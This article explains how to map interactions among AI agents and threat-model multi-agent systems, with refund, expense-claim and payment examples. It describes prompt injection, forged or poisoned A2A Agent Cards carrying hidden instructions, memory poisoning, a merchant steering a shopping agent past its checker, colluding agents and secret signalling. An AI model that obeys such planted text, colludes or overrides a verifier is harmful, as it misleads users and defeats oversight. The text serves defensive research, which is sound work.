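# Mapping how AI agents interact, and threat modelling for multi-agent systems

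## What a map of interacting agents shows

A map of interacting AI agents records which agents can affect which others, and through what channel. Threat modelling means working out in advance what could go wrong in a system, what or who could cause it, and how. Researchers and engineers have begun to combine the two because a group of agents can cause harm that testing each agent separately doesn't reveal. For example, a wrong figure or a planted instruction can pass from one agent to the next and cause damage several steps from where it started.

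An *agent* is a large language model that software runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into three steps, in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome. By this definition, a model that answers one question and stops is not an agent.

A *multi-agent system* consists of two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the channels: messages, shared state, collective decisions such as votes, and delegated actions. The number of language models doesn't matter. Five agents running on one model form a multi-agent system if they act as separate participants, but a single participant that consults three models internally does not.

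*Shared memory* is a store that several agents read and write, so something one agent saves can influence another days later without any message between them. *Delegation* means giving another agent a task, often with some authority, such as permission to spend money. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task among other agents and collects their results. Commercial coding assistants already work this way. Apart from these assistants, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 seldom connected agents on purpose, but agents working for different employees could still interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase. A map that lists only the intended connections will omit these interactions.

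Two standards cover many of the connections on such a map. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets independent agents hand work to one another, and has more than 150 supporting organisations according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) describe a restaurant manager's agent that reads the stock list through MCP and orders a missing ingredient from a supplier's agent through A2A. It is convenient that the restaurant does not need to see how the supplier's agent does its work, but this makes a complete map harder to draw.

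### A refund service drawn as a graph

In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) built a customer service department out of five agents that decide on refunds, exchanges and repairs. A customer-facing agent takes the request, a database agent looks up the order, a policy agent applies the rules on returns, a transaction agent carries out the payment, and a supervisor agent oversees the decision. Each has only the records or powers its role requires, so none can settle a case alone.

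In an *interaction graph* of this department, each agent is a point, or *node*, and an arrow, or *directed edge*, runs from one agent to another if the first can send the second a message. If the supervisor exchanges messages with each of the other four agents, and those four never message each other directly, the graph has eight edges, one in each direction between the supervisor and each other agent. The supervisor is then a *hub*, a node with far more connections than the rest. A *path* is a series of edges followed in the direction of the arrows, such as database agent to supervisor to transaction agent. Agent B is *reachable* from agent A if a path leads from A to B.

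The shape of the graph is its *topology*. Li and colleagues connected the same five roles in several topologies. Five agents make twenty possible ordered pairs of sender and receiver, and the topology determines which of those pairs are connected.

| Topology | Directed edges | Pairs in which the sender can reach the receiver | Most steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (each agent passes work to the next) | 4 | 10 of 20 | 4 |
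| Ring (a chain whose end joins its beginning) | 5 | 20 of 20 | 4 |
| Hub (all traffic goes through one agent) | 8 | 20 of 20 | 2 |
| Mesh (every agent talks to every other) | 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 |

A single extra edge turns the chain into a ring and doubles the number of reachable pairs. But an edge means only that a message may pass, so reachability means only that a fault could arrive. What happens to the fault on the way depends on how the agents handle it. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one bad retrieval in a pipeline may contaminate everything downstream. An orchestrator can stop the same error by comparing its workers' answers with independent evidence, or make it worse by sending one corrupted premise to all of them.

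*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also includes documents and other artifacts as nodes. For the refund service, this means adding the table of orders, with an edge from it to the database agent. The edge is useful if the table contains a mistake, because it shows that the mistake can reach that agent.

### One wrong record

Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days. A customer asks for a refund on headphones that arrived 45 days ago, but the order table shows that they arrived 15 days ago because a clerk typed the wrong month. The database agent copies the recorded date exactly, and the supervisor forwards it to the policy agent, which compares 15 with 30 and answers that the customer is eligible. The supervisor approves the refund because the request, order record and policy ruling all agree. The transaction agent then pays because the approval came from the agent authorized to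 give it.

The fault travelled from the order table to the database agent, to the supervisor, to the policy agent, back to the supervisor and on to the transaction agent. Yet each agent passes when tested separately. The database agent reported what the table contained, the policy agent applied the right rule correctly to the date it had, the supervisor followed the evidence, and the transaction agent paid only on a valid approval. But the supervisor counted one piece of evidence as two, because the policy ruling rested on the same wrong date as the database report. No agent checked the final result against the task as a whole, a missing safeguard that Reid and colleagues call a "task verification gap".

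When Li and colleagues rewrote the database agent's message in their version of the service, a correct "deny" became an "approve". They also found that the other agents treated database reports as facts but were more sceptical of what came from the customer.

The refund service did have a faulty part, the record, and better data checks would have caught it. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that involves no false record and no attacker. Several service agents can each grant an unhappy customer a credit up to their own limit, and the company also caps the total per customer. If the cap is $100 and each agent may grant $60, two agents can exceed the cap while each stays within its own limit. The customer's complaint is resolved, so a test that checks only whether the task succeeded would pass.

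People often start with a simple formula when thinking about multi-agent systems. If each of *n* stages succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole system succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Five stages that are each right 99% of the time would therefore all be right about 95% of the time. *Maat* (2026) presents this only as intuition, because later agents reuse and build on what earlier agents produced, so their errors are not independent and an early error may grow.

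### "Depends on" and "sends information to"

An edge means "sends information to" in an interaction graph but "depends on" in an *ecosystem graph*, and confusing the two leads to bad maps. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) defines the dependencies of a dataset, model or application as whatever its makers required to build it. For instance, the image generator Stable Diffusion depends on the dataset LAION-5B, and the editing tool Stable Diffusion Reimagine depends on Stable Diffusion.

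The refund service looks different on the two graphs. In each of Li and colleagues' runs, all five agents used the same language model. That model is the hub on an ecosystem graph because all five agents depend on it, but it does not appear on the interaction graph, where the supervisor is the hub. If the model tends to misread dates in a certain format, all five agents have that defect without any message spreading it, so cutting the connections between them would not help. The clerk's typing error, by contrast, can be shown on the interaction graph but not on a graph of models and datasets.

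Shared dependencies also weaken the checks that agents perform on each other. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. A supervisor that runs on the same model as the agent it supervises is probably even less independent.

### What a threat model adds

A graph doesn't show which routes are more worrying than others. To judge that, an analyst needs a *threat model*, which specifies what needs protection, from whom or what, and by which route harm could arrive. People tend to skip the second part. Schneier (1999) argued in *Attack Trees* that "security" has no meaning until somebody asks "Secure from whom?" Shostack (2008) pointed out in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that people use the term "threat model" loosely. Some mean a statement of requirements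 and others mean the full analysis of a design, and "threat" can refer to either the attacker or what might go wrong.

For multi-agent systems, Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions from which an attacker can start. Applied to the refund service, they are roughly these:

- An external adversary controls content or a service outside the system, such as a courier's tracking page that the database agent reads.
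- A user-level adversary is a customer who writes to the customer-facing agent.
- A member adversary controls one of the five agents.
- An infrastructure adversary controls something the agents share, such as the order table or the software that routes their messages.

What an attacker can do depends on more than their position. Two people who can both reach the order table may differ in what they can change there and for how long, so Yang and colleagues also want a threat model to state the attacker's capabilities and persistence, as well as the party and property being protected. A usable entry is concrete, and Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* calls for the actor, the preconditions, the action and the consequences. For example, a customer on a site that lets customers edit delivery details moves the delivery date forward, and the company pays a refund it does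 not owe.

If the fault had come from the clerk who typed the wrong month instead of from that customer, everything after the order table would be the same. The term *failure path* is useful because it covers both malice and honest mistakes. It means the sequence of nodes and edges along which a fault or an attack travels from its entry to the harm. Reid and colleagues call the innocent kind a "cascading reliability failure", in which one agent's error reaches another agent that accepts it as valid input.

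The starting point still matters for judging how likely a path is. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues observed in *Threat Modeling* that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of showing up by accident is a real danger once somebody can trigger it deliberately. A low accident rate is therefore poor evidence of safety against attackers. But an analysis that considers only attackers will leave out the clerk and the compensation cap.

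### Tools borrowed from older software

Most threat modelling for agents adapts existing security engineering methods. Microsoft has had documented methods since 1999, when Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder wrote an internal paper on threats to the company's products. Its engineers settled on the *data-flow diagram* to represent a system. The diagram has four kinds of element: processes, which act on data; data stores, which hold it; data flows, which carry it; and external entities, which are outside the builders' control. The engineers added *trust boundaries*, dotted lines that separate parts with different levels of privilege. Shostack says they chose these diagrams because they are easy to understand and because many attacks on software involve data moving through it.

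Analysts go through the diagram element by element using the *STRIDE* checklist, whose letters stand for six threats: spoofing (claiming a false identity), tampering (changing data without permission), repudiation (doing something and then denying it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers without authorisation). In the version that Hernan and colleagues describe, all six threats apply to processes; tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores; and spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities.

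A diagram of the refund service would show the five agents as processes, the order table and the returns policy as data stores, and the customer and the payment system as external entities. It would have thirteen flows: eight between agents, two between the customer and the customer-facing agent, one from each data store and one to the payment system. These 22 elements produce 79 questions, which a small team could work through in a few sessions. One question covers tampering with the order table, so the team is likely to consider the dishonest customer, but unlikely to consider the clerk, who had permission to edit the record. None of the questions covers whether several permitted credits add up to a forbidden total.

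Hernan and colleagues conceded, long before language models arrived, that nobody could yet show that components which each resist an attack will still resist it when combined. They wrote that "frequently threats materialize only when systems are joined to create larger systems". Microsoft's guidance warns that STRIDE can miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch. Shostack criticized that advice, reporting that many engineers had no idea how to follow it. He suggested that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to understand the difficulty. A checklist at least gives non-experts a place to start.

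In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues judge that STRIDE is not enough by itself for systems built on generative AI. Several groups have extended it. *ASTRIDE* (2025), for example, adds AI-specific threats such as *prompt injection*, in which an agent wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction.

An *attack tree* works in the opposite direction, starting from the harm. Schneier puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. In his example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or arranging for the installers to fit it badly. These options are joined by OR. Steps that are all needed are joined by AND. To overhear the combination, for instance, the thief must listen in and also get the owner to say it aloud. Analysts can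 attach costs to the lowest branches and work upwards, since an OR costs as much as its cheapest option and an AND costs the sum of its parts. In the refund service, the root might be "receive a refund that is not due", with altering the order record as one branch and deceiving the customer-facing agent as another. The tree leaves out any attack its maker didn't think of, so Schneier's remedy was to give it to somebody else and ask what was missing.

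Researchers have since looked for failure paths among agents in different ways. Some catalogue dependencies, analyse designs with expert checklists, write scenarios or use rules to derive attack paths. Others model mathematically how an error spreads, or run experiments on groups of agents. Still others measure agents in use or reconstruct events from logs and incident reports, and one review covers 197 studies.

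## Catalogues of what depends on what: ecosystem graphs

Drawing an ecosystem graph requires finding out what went into each dataset, model and product. Companies publish this information in scattered places, if they publish it at all. In March 2023 the Stanford team that coined the term began to collect it in a public catalogue, also called Ecosystem Graphs. The first count covered 262 assets (64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications) from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between the assets. At launch, Bommasani and colleagues said the catalogue should help people answer questions such as who has power in the industry and where to report a bug in a product built on somebody else's model.

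Each asset has an *ecosystem card* that gives its name, maker, creation date, dependencies and licence, along with the uses its maker allows or forbids. Some fields apply to only one type of asset. A dataset's card records what its makers deliberately included or filtered out, a model's card records training costs such as carbon emissions, and an application's card records how its builders adapted the underlying model. Other fields cover what happens after release, including known failures and whether users have a way to report problems.

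The team gathered most entries by hand, checking new research papers every day and following developers' blogs, social media accounts and press coverage. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, already held more than 150,000 models, so the team included only assets that were prominent, unusually influential or typical of a wider class. Every entry needed a public source, and a vetted maintainer reviewed every change. When annotators looked for a fact and found nothing, they recorded "Unknown" if the fact had to exist and "None" otherwise. Missing training emissions, for example, were "Unknown", because every model has some figure, even if it is zero. The distinction lets readers count the facts that developers have not disclosed.

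### Following a fault downstream

The catalogue's most obvious safety use is to find out which products a faulty dataset or model could affect. Each card lists what its asset depends on, but not what depends on it, because nobody can name every product built on something like ChatGPT. An analyst therefore has to search the cards in reverse. Suppose that investigators find harmful images in LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion:

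1. The analyst starts a list of suspects with LAION-5B on it.
2. A search for cards that name LAION-5B as a dependency adds Stable Diffusion.
3. A search for cards that name Stable Diffusion adds the editing tool Stable Diffusion Reimagine.
4. The analyst repeats the search until a round adds nothing new, then picks out the applications and looks up who runs them. Here that is Stability AI, which offers the tool to the public on its Clipdrop service.

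A suspect product isn't necessarily faulty. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on a filtered version of LAION-5B, so someone would have to check whether the filter had removed the images. The catalogue also merges near-identical assets into one node. Developers filter The Pile, a popular dataset, in different ways, but their versions share a node, so a product built on a clean version would still be a suspect. Bommasani and colleagues accepted this because they put usefulness above faithfulness. A missing dependency is worse, because the product never appears on the list of suspects.

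Even a perfect list of dependencies would not ensure that anyone is warned about a fault. Bommasani and colleagues compare AI with the American car industry, where a regulator can trace faults in different makes of car to a shared part and has recalled more than 390 million cars since 1966. In 2024 they found no equivalent for AI models, and often no public channel for sending complaints back up the supply chain.

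A search that starts from a hub produces a long list of suspects. Bommasani and colleagues' main example of a hub is ChatGPT, which supports many applications. They recommend that auditors look at hubs first, because a flaw or outage in one could affect companies that have no dealings with each other. That seems sensible, although the number of dependents is a crude guide to importance. An application adds one edge to ChatGPT whether it has a hundred users or a hundred million.

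### What the public record leaves out

Bommasani and colleagues call the undisclosed part of the supply chain "dark matter". For example, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 gave no details of the training data, so nobody outside the company can add the datasets to the graph, even though they must exist. Applications are especially obscure because many companies advertise that a product uses generative AI, or OpenAI's models, without naming the model.

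The catalogue's growth fits this complaint. By the 2024 version of the paper, it listed 568 assets from 117 organisations. Models had nearly tripled to 359, but applications had risen only from 70 to 97. Thin coverage of applications is a problem because the downstream search is supposed to end there.

The team replies that competitors already know much of what companies withhold, and that partial transparency is better for the public than none. They suggest that each major developer appoint someone to keep its entries correct, and that governments could make upkeep compulsory. The first argument is good, but it doesn't apply to real commercial secrets, which may well include the sources of training data.

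Another weakness is that all edges look alike. The edge from a dataset to a model is the same whether the model was trained entirely on that dataset or took only a tiny fraction of its data from it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use the cards to supply context, since a proper description of how developers trained a model can run to dozens of pages. A person can read that context, but a program that follows edges automatically can't do much with it.

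Upkeep was the hardest problem. Developers released more than 50 assets in one week of May 2024, and existing entries can also go out of date, as when Microsoft changed the licence of its Phi-2 model months after release. The authors were then updating the catalogue weekly but warned that their own efforts would increasingly fall short. Britain's competition regulator relied on the catalogue for a 2023 report on the market, which found that 42% of the tracked models had openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The 2024 AI Index, an annual survey of trends in the field, used it as the only source for its analyses of foundation models, large models that others adapt for many purposes.

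Regular maintenance of the catalogue has probably stopped. Code Maven's *stanford-crfm*, a list of the Stanford centre's software projects, dates the catalogue's last change to 10 October 2024. A March 2026 copy of Stanford CRFM's own project list gives a last update in January 2025 for an unnamed entry that appears to be the same project. Yet in late 2025 the project page for Bommasani and colleagues' work still described the catalogue as "an ongoing effort".

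### Family trees of models

Later researchers replaced hand-picked entries with links collected automatically from Hugging Face, where developers can tag a model with the model they derived it from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to build family trees from data on 1.86 million models. The edges in these trees are more informative than Stanford's because each has a type. A developer may *fine-tune* a model by training it further, *quantize* it by storing its numbers less precisely, attach a small trained *adapter*, or *merge* several models into one. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 shows 146 known descendants over five generations. Eighteen of them derive directly from Granite 3.1, and only two of those eighteen have descendants of their own.

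Important information gets lost on the way down these trees. Parent and child had different licences in about 15% of the 320,065 pairs that Laufer and colleagues could compare. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the licence too, and it restricts some uses. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often have one of two permissive licences without those conditions. On average, a parent's description is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have descriptions with signs of automatic generation. An application builder who reads only the child's page could easily miss a warning on the parent's.

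Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, started from products instead. They collected 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, of which 2,008 listed the models they used. These lists gave 2,975 models, and a program then followed declared fine-tuning links in both directions until it had 109,211. About 90% of these descend from 161 models, but the method exaggerates the concentration. The program collected all the relatives of models already in use, so large families were bound to dominate, and it could not reach any model unrelated to the original 2,975. The 90% figure therefore doesn't describe Hugging Face as a whole.

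The same work shows how much the downstream search depends on where it starts:

- **Software libraries** are easy to trace, because developers list them in a file that other software uses to install the application. About 49% of the applications depended on a library with a known vulnerability.
- **Models** are harder. Nearly half of the applications declared none.
- **Datasets** are close to untraceable. Ma and colleagues found only 68 links between datasets, among 2,406 that they had identified with the help of a language model and manual checks.

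A search that starts from a poisoned dataset would usually stop almost immediately for lack of recorded links, so it would not show whether the poison had spread.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, ran the downstream search on 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as of January 2026, many because their files can run hidden code on the computer that loads them. They looked for the models' names in public code and in applications hosted on Hugging Face, and used the tags to find derivatives. About 22% of the flagged models appeared in public code, across 5,040 projects. The search also found 1,239 hosted applications and 419 fine-tuned derivatives.

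One sentiment classifier could be traced through every layer. It appeared in 449 code projects and 82 hosted applications, and developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. One of the code projects, Activepieces, used it in a plug-in and distributed that code in ready-to-run software packages. Only four of the 24 derivatives had moved to a safer file format. The flaw probably didn't survive in those four, but the edge from parent to child is the same for all 24.

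These figures measure exposure rather than harm. A program can name a model in code that nobody runs, and the flagged model with the most mentions is a dummy that Hugging Face made for software tests. But Nguyen and colleagues searched only public code, so they would have missed any company that uses a flagged model privately. They also analysed how 817 of the projects used the models, and none of the recurring patterns they found included code that checked where a model came from.

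All of these catalogues rely on developers to declare a model's parent. Researchers are now trying to recover undeclared links from the models themselves. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) uses what language models know as evidence of parentage, which it captures by sampling 50 prompts from each of six datasets and collecting five answers per prompt. It tests this method only on language models from Hugging Face. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to rebuild whole family trees. Such methods could eventually fill some of the gaps in these catalogues, at least where researchers have access to the models.

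### When the nodes are agents

The nearest equivalent for agents is the AI Agent Index, a public database that Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The AI Agent Index*. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition, which covers fewer systems in more depth and was still the current edition on the index's website in June 2026. The team chose 30 widely used, general-purpose agents from 95 candidates: 12 chat products, 5 that operate a web browser or a device, and 13 that automate work inside businesses. For each agent, they recorded 45 facts as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with the developers.

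The index is a table, but it records some of the dependencies that a graph would show as edges. Nearly all 30 agents rely on models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Staufer and colleagues warn that price changes, outages or a decline in a model's safety could therefore affect many agents at once. They also see an advantage, since evaluators can concentrate on a few models. Nine of the agents let customers choose between providers, which may reduce the effect of an outage but means that the index can't record a fixed dependency for them.

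Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several parts fail together for one reason. A shared model can make this much more likely than it looks. Suppose that three agents check every refund claim, and each wrongly approves 1% of bad claims. If their mistakes were independent, all three would approve one bad claim in a million. But if a tenth of each agent's mistakes come from a flaw in the shared model that misleads all three on the same claims, they would all approve about one in a thousand. An ecosystem graph can show that the agents share a model, but measuring what fraction of their mistakes is shared requires testing them on the same cases.

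The graph can also overstate what agents have in common. "Claude" and "GPT" each cover many versions, and a flaw in one version may be absent from another, though an outage at the provider could still stop both.

Datasets and models don't do anything until someone runs them, so a catalogue of what went into them covers a good deal of what matters. Agents act, and what they can damage depends on facts that Stanford's cards had no reason to include. For the refund service from earlier, the additions would look something like this:

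| Addition | What to record | Refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Programs and data the agent can use | The transaction agent can call the payment system |
| Permissions | What it may do with them, and when a person must approve | It may pay up to a set amount without asking |
| Owners | Who supplies, configures and runs each part | One firm supplies the model, another the agent software, and the shop sets the rules |
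| Links made while running | What the agent contacted, and when | The database agent read a courier's tracking page on Tuesday |

Public sources cover these unevenly. Twenty of the 30 agents support MCP and six support A2A, but support for a standard shows only that an agent could connect to something. Automated counts of MCP tools and hosts help show what is available. A firm that keeps an inventory of its own agents can record their permissions and use these to compute risk scores.

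Ownership is complicated because several parties share control. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses set up agents from templates and runs them on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every way customers will use the agents, and the customers can't inspect the model. If such an agent makes a harmful payment, an investigator would need to follow several edges in the graph, including the one to OpenAI's model.

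Links that agents make while running are the hardest to catalogue, because some don't exist until the agent acts. A new email or a database change can start some business agents without anyone asking, and a browser agent may visit a site unknown to its developer. The site often can't record the visit properly either, because only seven of the 30 agents publish stable details by which a website can recognise them, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that a site could verify where they came from.

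Staufer and colleagues face the same limits as the Stanford team. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, and the gaps were worst for safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. They gave companies four weeks to suggest corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. They did not test how the agents behave, so the index can't show whether a documented safeguard works.

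Better disclosure would fix some of this, but a complete list of dependencies would still leave out the messages agents send each other. If the shop's agent runs on Claude, a courier's agent runs on Gemini, and the two share no tools or datasets, an ecosystem graph shows no link between them, even if the courier's agent sends the shop's agent delivery dates through A2A.

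## Threat modelling by layers and checklists

A fault can start in a message between agents or in the models, databases and servers behind them, and neither kind of graph covers all of these. Some security engineers therefore check a system one layer at a time, using a list of known threats for each layer. MAESTRO is a common choice for agents. Huang (2025) set it out in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published in February 2025 on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Huang reviewed STRIDE and five other established methods and judged that they deal poorly with agents that affect one another, for instance by colluding to manipulate prices.

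MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers, from the language model at the bottom to the "agent ecosystem" at the top, where agents interact with users, businesses and other agents. An analyst assigns each component to a layer and checks it against that layer's list of threats. The analyst then looks for threats that cross layers, ranks all the threats by likelihood and impact, chooses defences, and repeats the process as the system changes.

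Huang lists 50 threats within individual layers, with some repetition (four of the layers include a version of denial of service), and only five that cross layers. In Huang's example of a cross-layer threat, an intruder breaks into the infrastructure that runs an agent (layer 4) and plants false data in the agent's data store (layer 2). The false data then corrupts the model (layer 1) at its next update.

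OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software, published its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* in April 2025. The guide combines these layers with a list of agent threats that OWASP had already published separately. *Threat Taxonomy*, a chapter of an independent playbook that retells the guide, gives the 15 core threats. Some concern a single agent, such as the misuse of its tools, while others concern the connections between agents, such as corrupted messages or false output that spreads through the system.

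An analyst can look for each kind of threat on the list in each layer. Memory poisoning, for example, could come from a document in layer 2 or from another agent's message in layer 7. Fifteen threats and seven layers make 105 combinations, though the analyst can dismiss many of them quickly.

### An invented rule about receipts

One of the guide's three case studies is a system that handles employees' expense claims. An agent reads each claim, looks up the company's policy and approves or rejects the claim, and a person checks a sample of the decisions. Most of the threats in this table come from *Case Studies*, another chapter of the playbook:

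| Layer | What it contains | What could go wrong with expense claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | The model approves a receipt once and flags the same receipt the next time |
| 2. Data operations | Stored documents and the software that searches them | The agent applies an old policy because nobody updated the search index |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that turns a model into an agent | The agent skips the validation step and goes straight to approval |
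| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and networks | A developer leaves the agent's login details in a code repository |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | An intruder deletes a few log entries and leaves the rest |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and legal controls, which apply to every other layer | The system applies a default spending limit instead of the department's own |
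| 7. Agent ecosystem | Other agents, outside systems and people | Reviewers receive so many claims that they approve them without reading |

These are all worth knowing about, and a team that took the components one at a time could find every one of them. *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios*, from the same playbook, describes a failure that such a team would probably miss:

1. The company requires receipts for expenses over $25. While working on a claim, the model invents a rule that expenses under $1,000 need no receipt.
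2. The agent saves its working notes in a memory that its search tool also reads.
3. An employee later claims $950 without a receipt. The agent searches for the rules on receipts and finds the invented one, which closely matches the question. Nothing marks it as the agent's own note.
4. The agent approves the claim and triggers the payment before anyone sees it.

A reviewer who looked only at the model would note that models sometimes produce false statements. A reviewer of the data store would check whether outsiders could alter the policy documents, and a reviewer of the tools would confirm that the agent used the approval tool correctly. They would all be right, but the failure depends on the route from the model's output back into the store, which none of the three reviews covers.

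Testing might also miss it. In the playbook's example, the model gives the correct policy 99 times out of 100 and an invented one once. Twenty independent test questions would have only an 18% chance of producing the invented policy. But a single occurrence in use could affect every later claim, because the agent can retrieve the saved rule each time.

Once somebody has noticed the route, the fix is simple. The company can keep the agent's notes apart from its policies, or record where each passage came from. A data-flow diagram could also have shown the route if its maker had drawn an arrow from the agent to the store. STRIDE's question about tampering might still not have helped, because the agent, like the clerk who mistyped the delivery date, had permission to write there.

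Despite the guide's title, this system has only one agent. The path gets worse with two agents. Suppose one answers employees' questions, another approves claims, and they share a memory. The first could invent the rule in a conversation about train tickets, and the second could approve a claim because of it weeks later. *Case Studies* describes the guide's cases as plausible scenarios, not real incidents, so they are evidence that a path could exist but not that it is common.

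### Failures inside one layer

Looking for threats that cross layers helps less when the problem arises within a single layer. In the earlier example of the compensation cap, both service agents belong to layer 7 and both have permission to grant credits, so nothing suspicious crosses between layers. Huang lists a corrupted goal that spreads from agent to agent, but most of the 13 threats in layer 7 concern impostors, registries and marketplaces, and none covers permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one.

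Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) looked for gaps of this kind and, in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, proposed 17 additional classes of threat. They judged that the guide covered seven of these partly and ten not at all. Several arise from how agents with different jobs interact. A verifier, which should only check work, may inherit permission to carry it out. A planner may force through a risky step despite the verifier's objections. Instructions may also change a little at each handover, until the last agent does something nobody asked for.

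One of their classes concerns the defences themselves. A filter that rewords messages, perhaps to stop agents from signalling secretly, can drop a detail that the receiving agent needs. The agent may then return the wrong records from a database. A map that shows the filter only as a safeguard would not show how it can cause this error.

Whether a list covers a threat is partly a matter of opinion. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt count the spread of false output between agents as only partly covered, because they think the guide treats such errors as isolated events. But one of OWASP's 15 core threats is "cascading hallucinations", which *Threat Taxonomy* defines as false output that spreads through the system, so another reader could fairly have marked the threat as covered.

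*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses a different set of seven layers, one of which is coordination between agents. Chu stresses that a combination of authorised actions can cause harm even when no single action is harmful. Such a failure is a property of the whole graph, so inspecting individual nodes won't reveal it.

Chu also classifies attacks by how long they take. An attack can happen within one call to a model, happen within one session, build up across sessions (as the invented receipt rule did), or lie dormant in a model's weights. The seven layers and four time classes give a grid of 28 cells, in which Chu placed 116 papers, some more than once. The six cells that combine the top three layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance) with the two slowest classes make up 21% of the grid but received only 9 of the 144 placements,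 or 6.3%. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested the two slowest classes.

Chu waived the usual citation requirement for 26 recent preprints because they covered neglected areas, so a stricter selection would probably have made the shortage look worse. But Chu assigned all the papers without a second person to check, and treats every cell's count as uncertain by at least one paper. The grid also measures where researchers have worked, which may differ from where the danger is.

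The survey makes a more ambitious claim, a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is a good reason not to rely on one filter, but many failures spread beyond one layer, so controls at other layers can still catch them. The receipt rule, for example, began in the model, but a person who happened to check the $950 payment could have caught it.

### Agents that find each other and agents that pay

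Analysts have applied MAESTRO to two of the protocols that connect agents. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies ten threats to systems that use A2A. Several involve the *Agent Card*, a public file in which an agent describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. An attacker could publish a forged card at a lookalike address and receive tasks meant for somebody else. An attacker could also hide instructions in a card's description, and another agent that reads the card might obey them.

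Both threats matter when drawing an interaction graph. Agents use cards to find partners while running, so a forged card can add a hostile node that wasn't there when the analyst drew the graph. A poisoned card can do harm before the two agents have begun a task together.

Habler and colleagues then worked through two imagined deployments, one for editing documents and one for analysing data. They traced a few paths across layers, such as a compromised card that lets an attacker take over a task. They rated the likelihood of trouble as high for document editing and medium to high for data analysis. They gave reasons for the ratings, such as the number of vendors involved, but their evidence comes from scenarios, not from attacks on a running system.

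*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) goes further in analysing the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025 to let shopping agents pay on behalf of users. The user's permission is recorded in signed digital documents called *mandates*, which the shop and the payment companies check. Since April 2026, the protocol has also let an agent complete a purchase after the user has left. The signatures protect a mandate once it exists, but not the catalogue pages, tool results and messages that influence what the agent puts in it.

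The team used MAESTRO to list 48 threats across five ways of deploying AP2. No complete public deployment existed, so they built a test system and ran five demonstrations on it, which together covered all eight threats they had rated High.

In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50. The shopping agent is made up of several smaller agents, including a checker that should object if a mandate exceeds the user's request. A change to the checker's instructions has made it accept exceptions that seem justified. A dishonest merchant's catalogue says that a $50 purchase may need a limit of up to $80, and the merchant's quotation tool returns the same range. The shopping agent drafts a mandate for up to $80, and the checker doesn't object. The user sees the $80 limit but no warning and approves it, and the merchant charges $80.

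Every signature in this chain is valid. The failure starts with the merchant's text, passes through the shopping agent and its checker, and reaches the payment companies only after the user has signed. Aviv and colleagues recommend enforcing the user's limit with ordinary software outside the model and never treating a merchant's text as a reason to raise it.

The threats also depend on how the parts connect. If the shopper's agent and the merchant's agent use the same MCP server, an attacker who controls that server can influence both sides of a sale. An analyst who examines one agent at a time would miss this kind of hub.

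The scores that Aviv and colleagues gave the threats are less sensitive to connections. They used this formula:

score = 0.97 × (*B* + *A*) / 2

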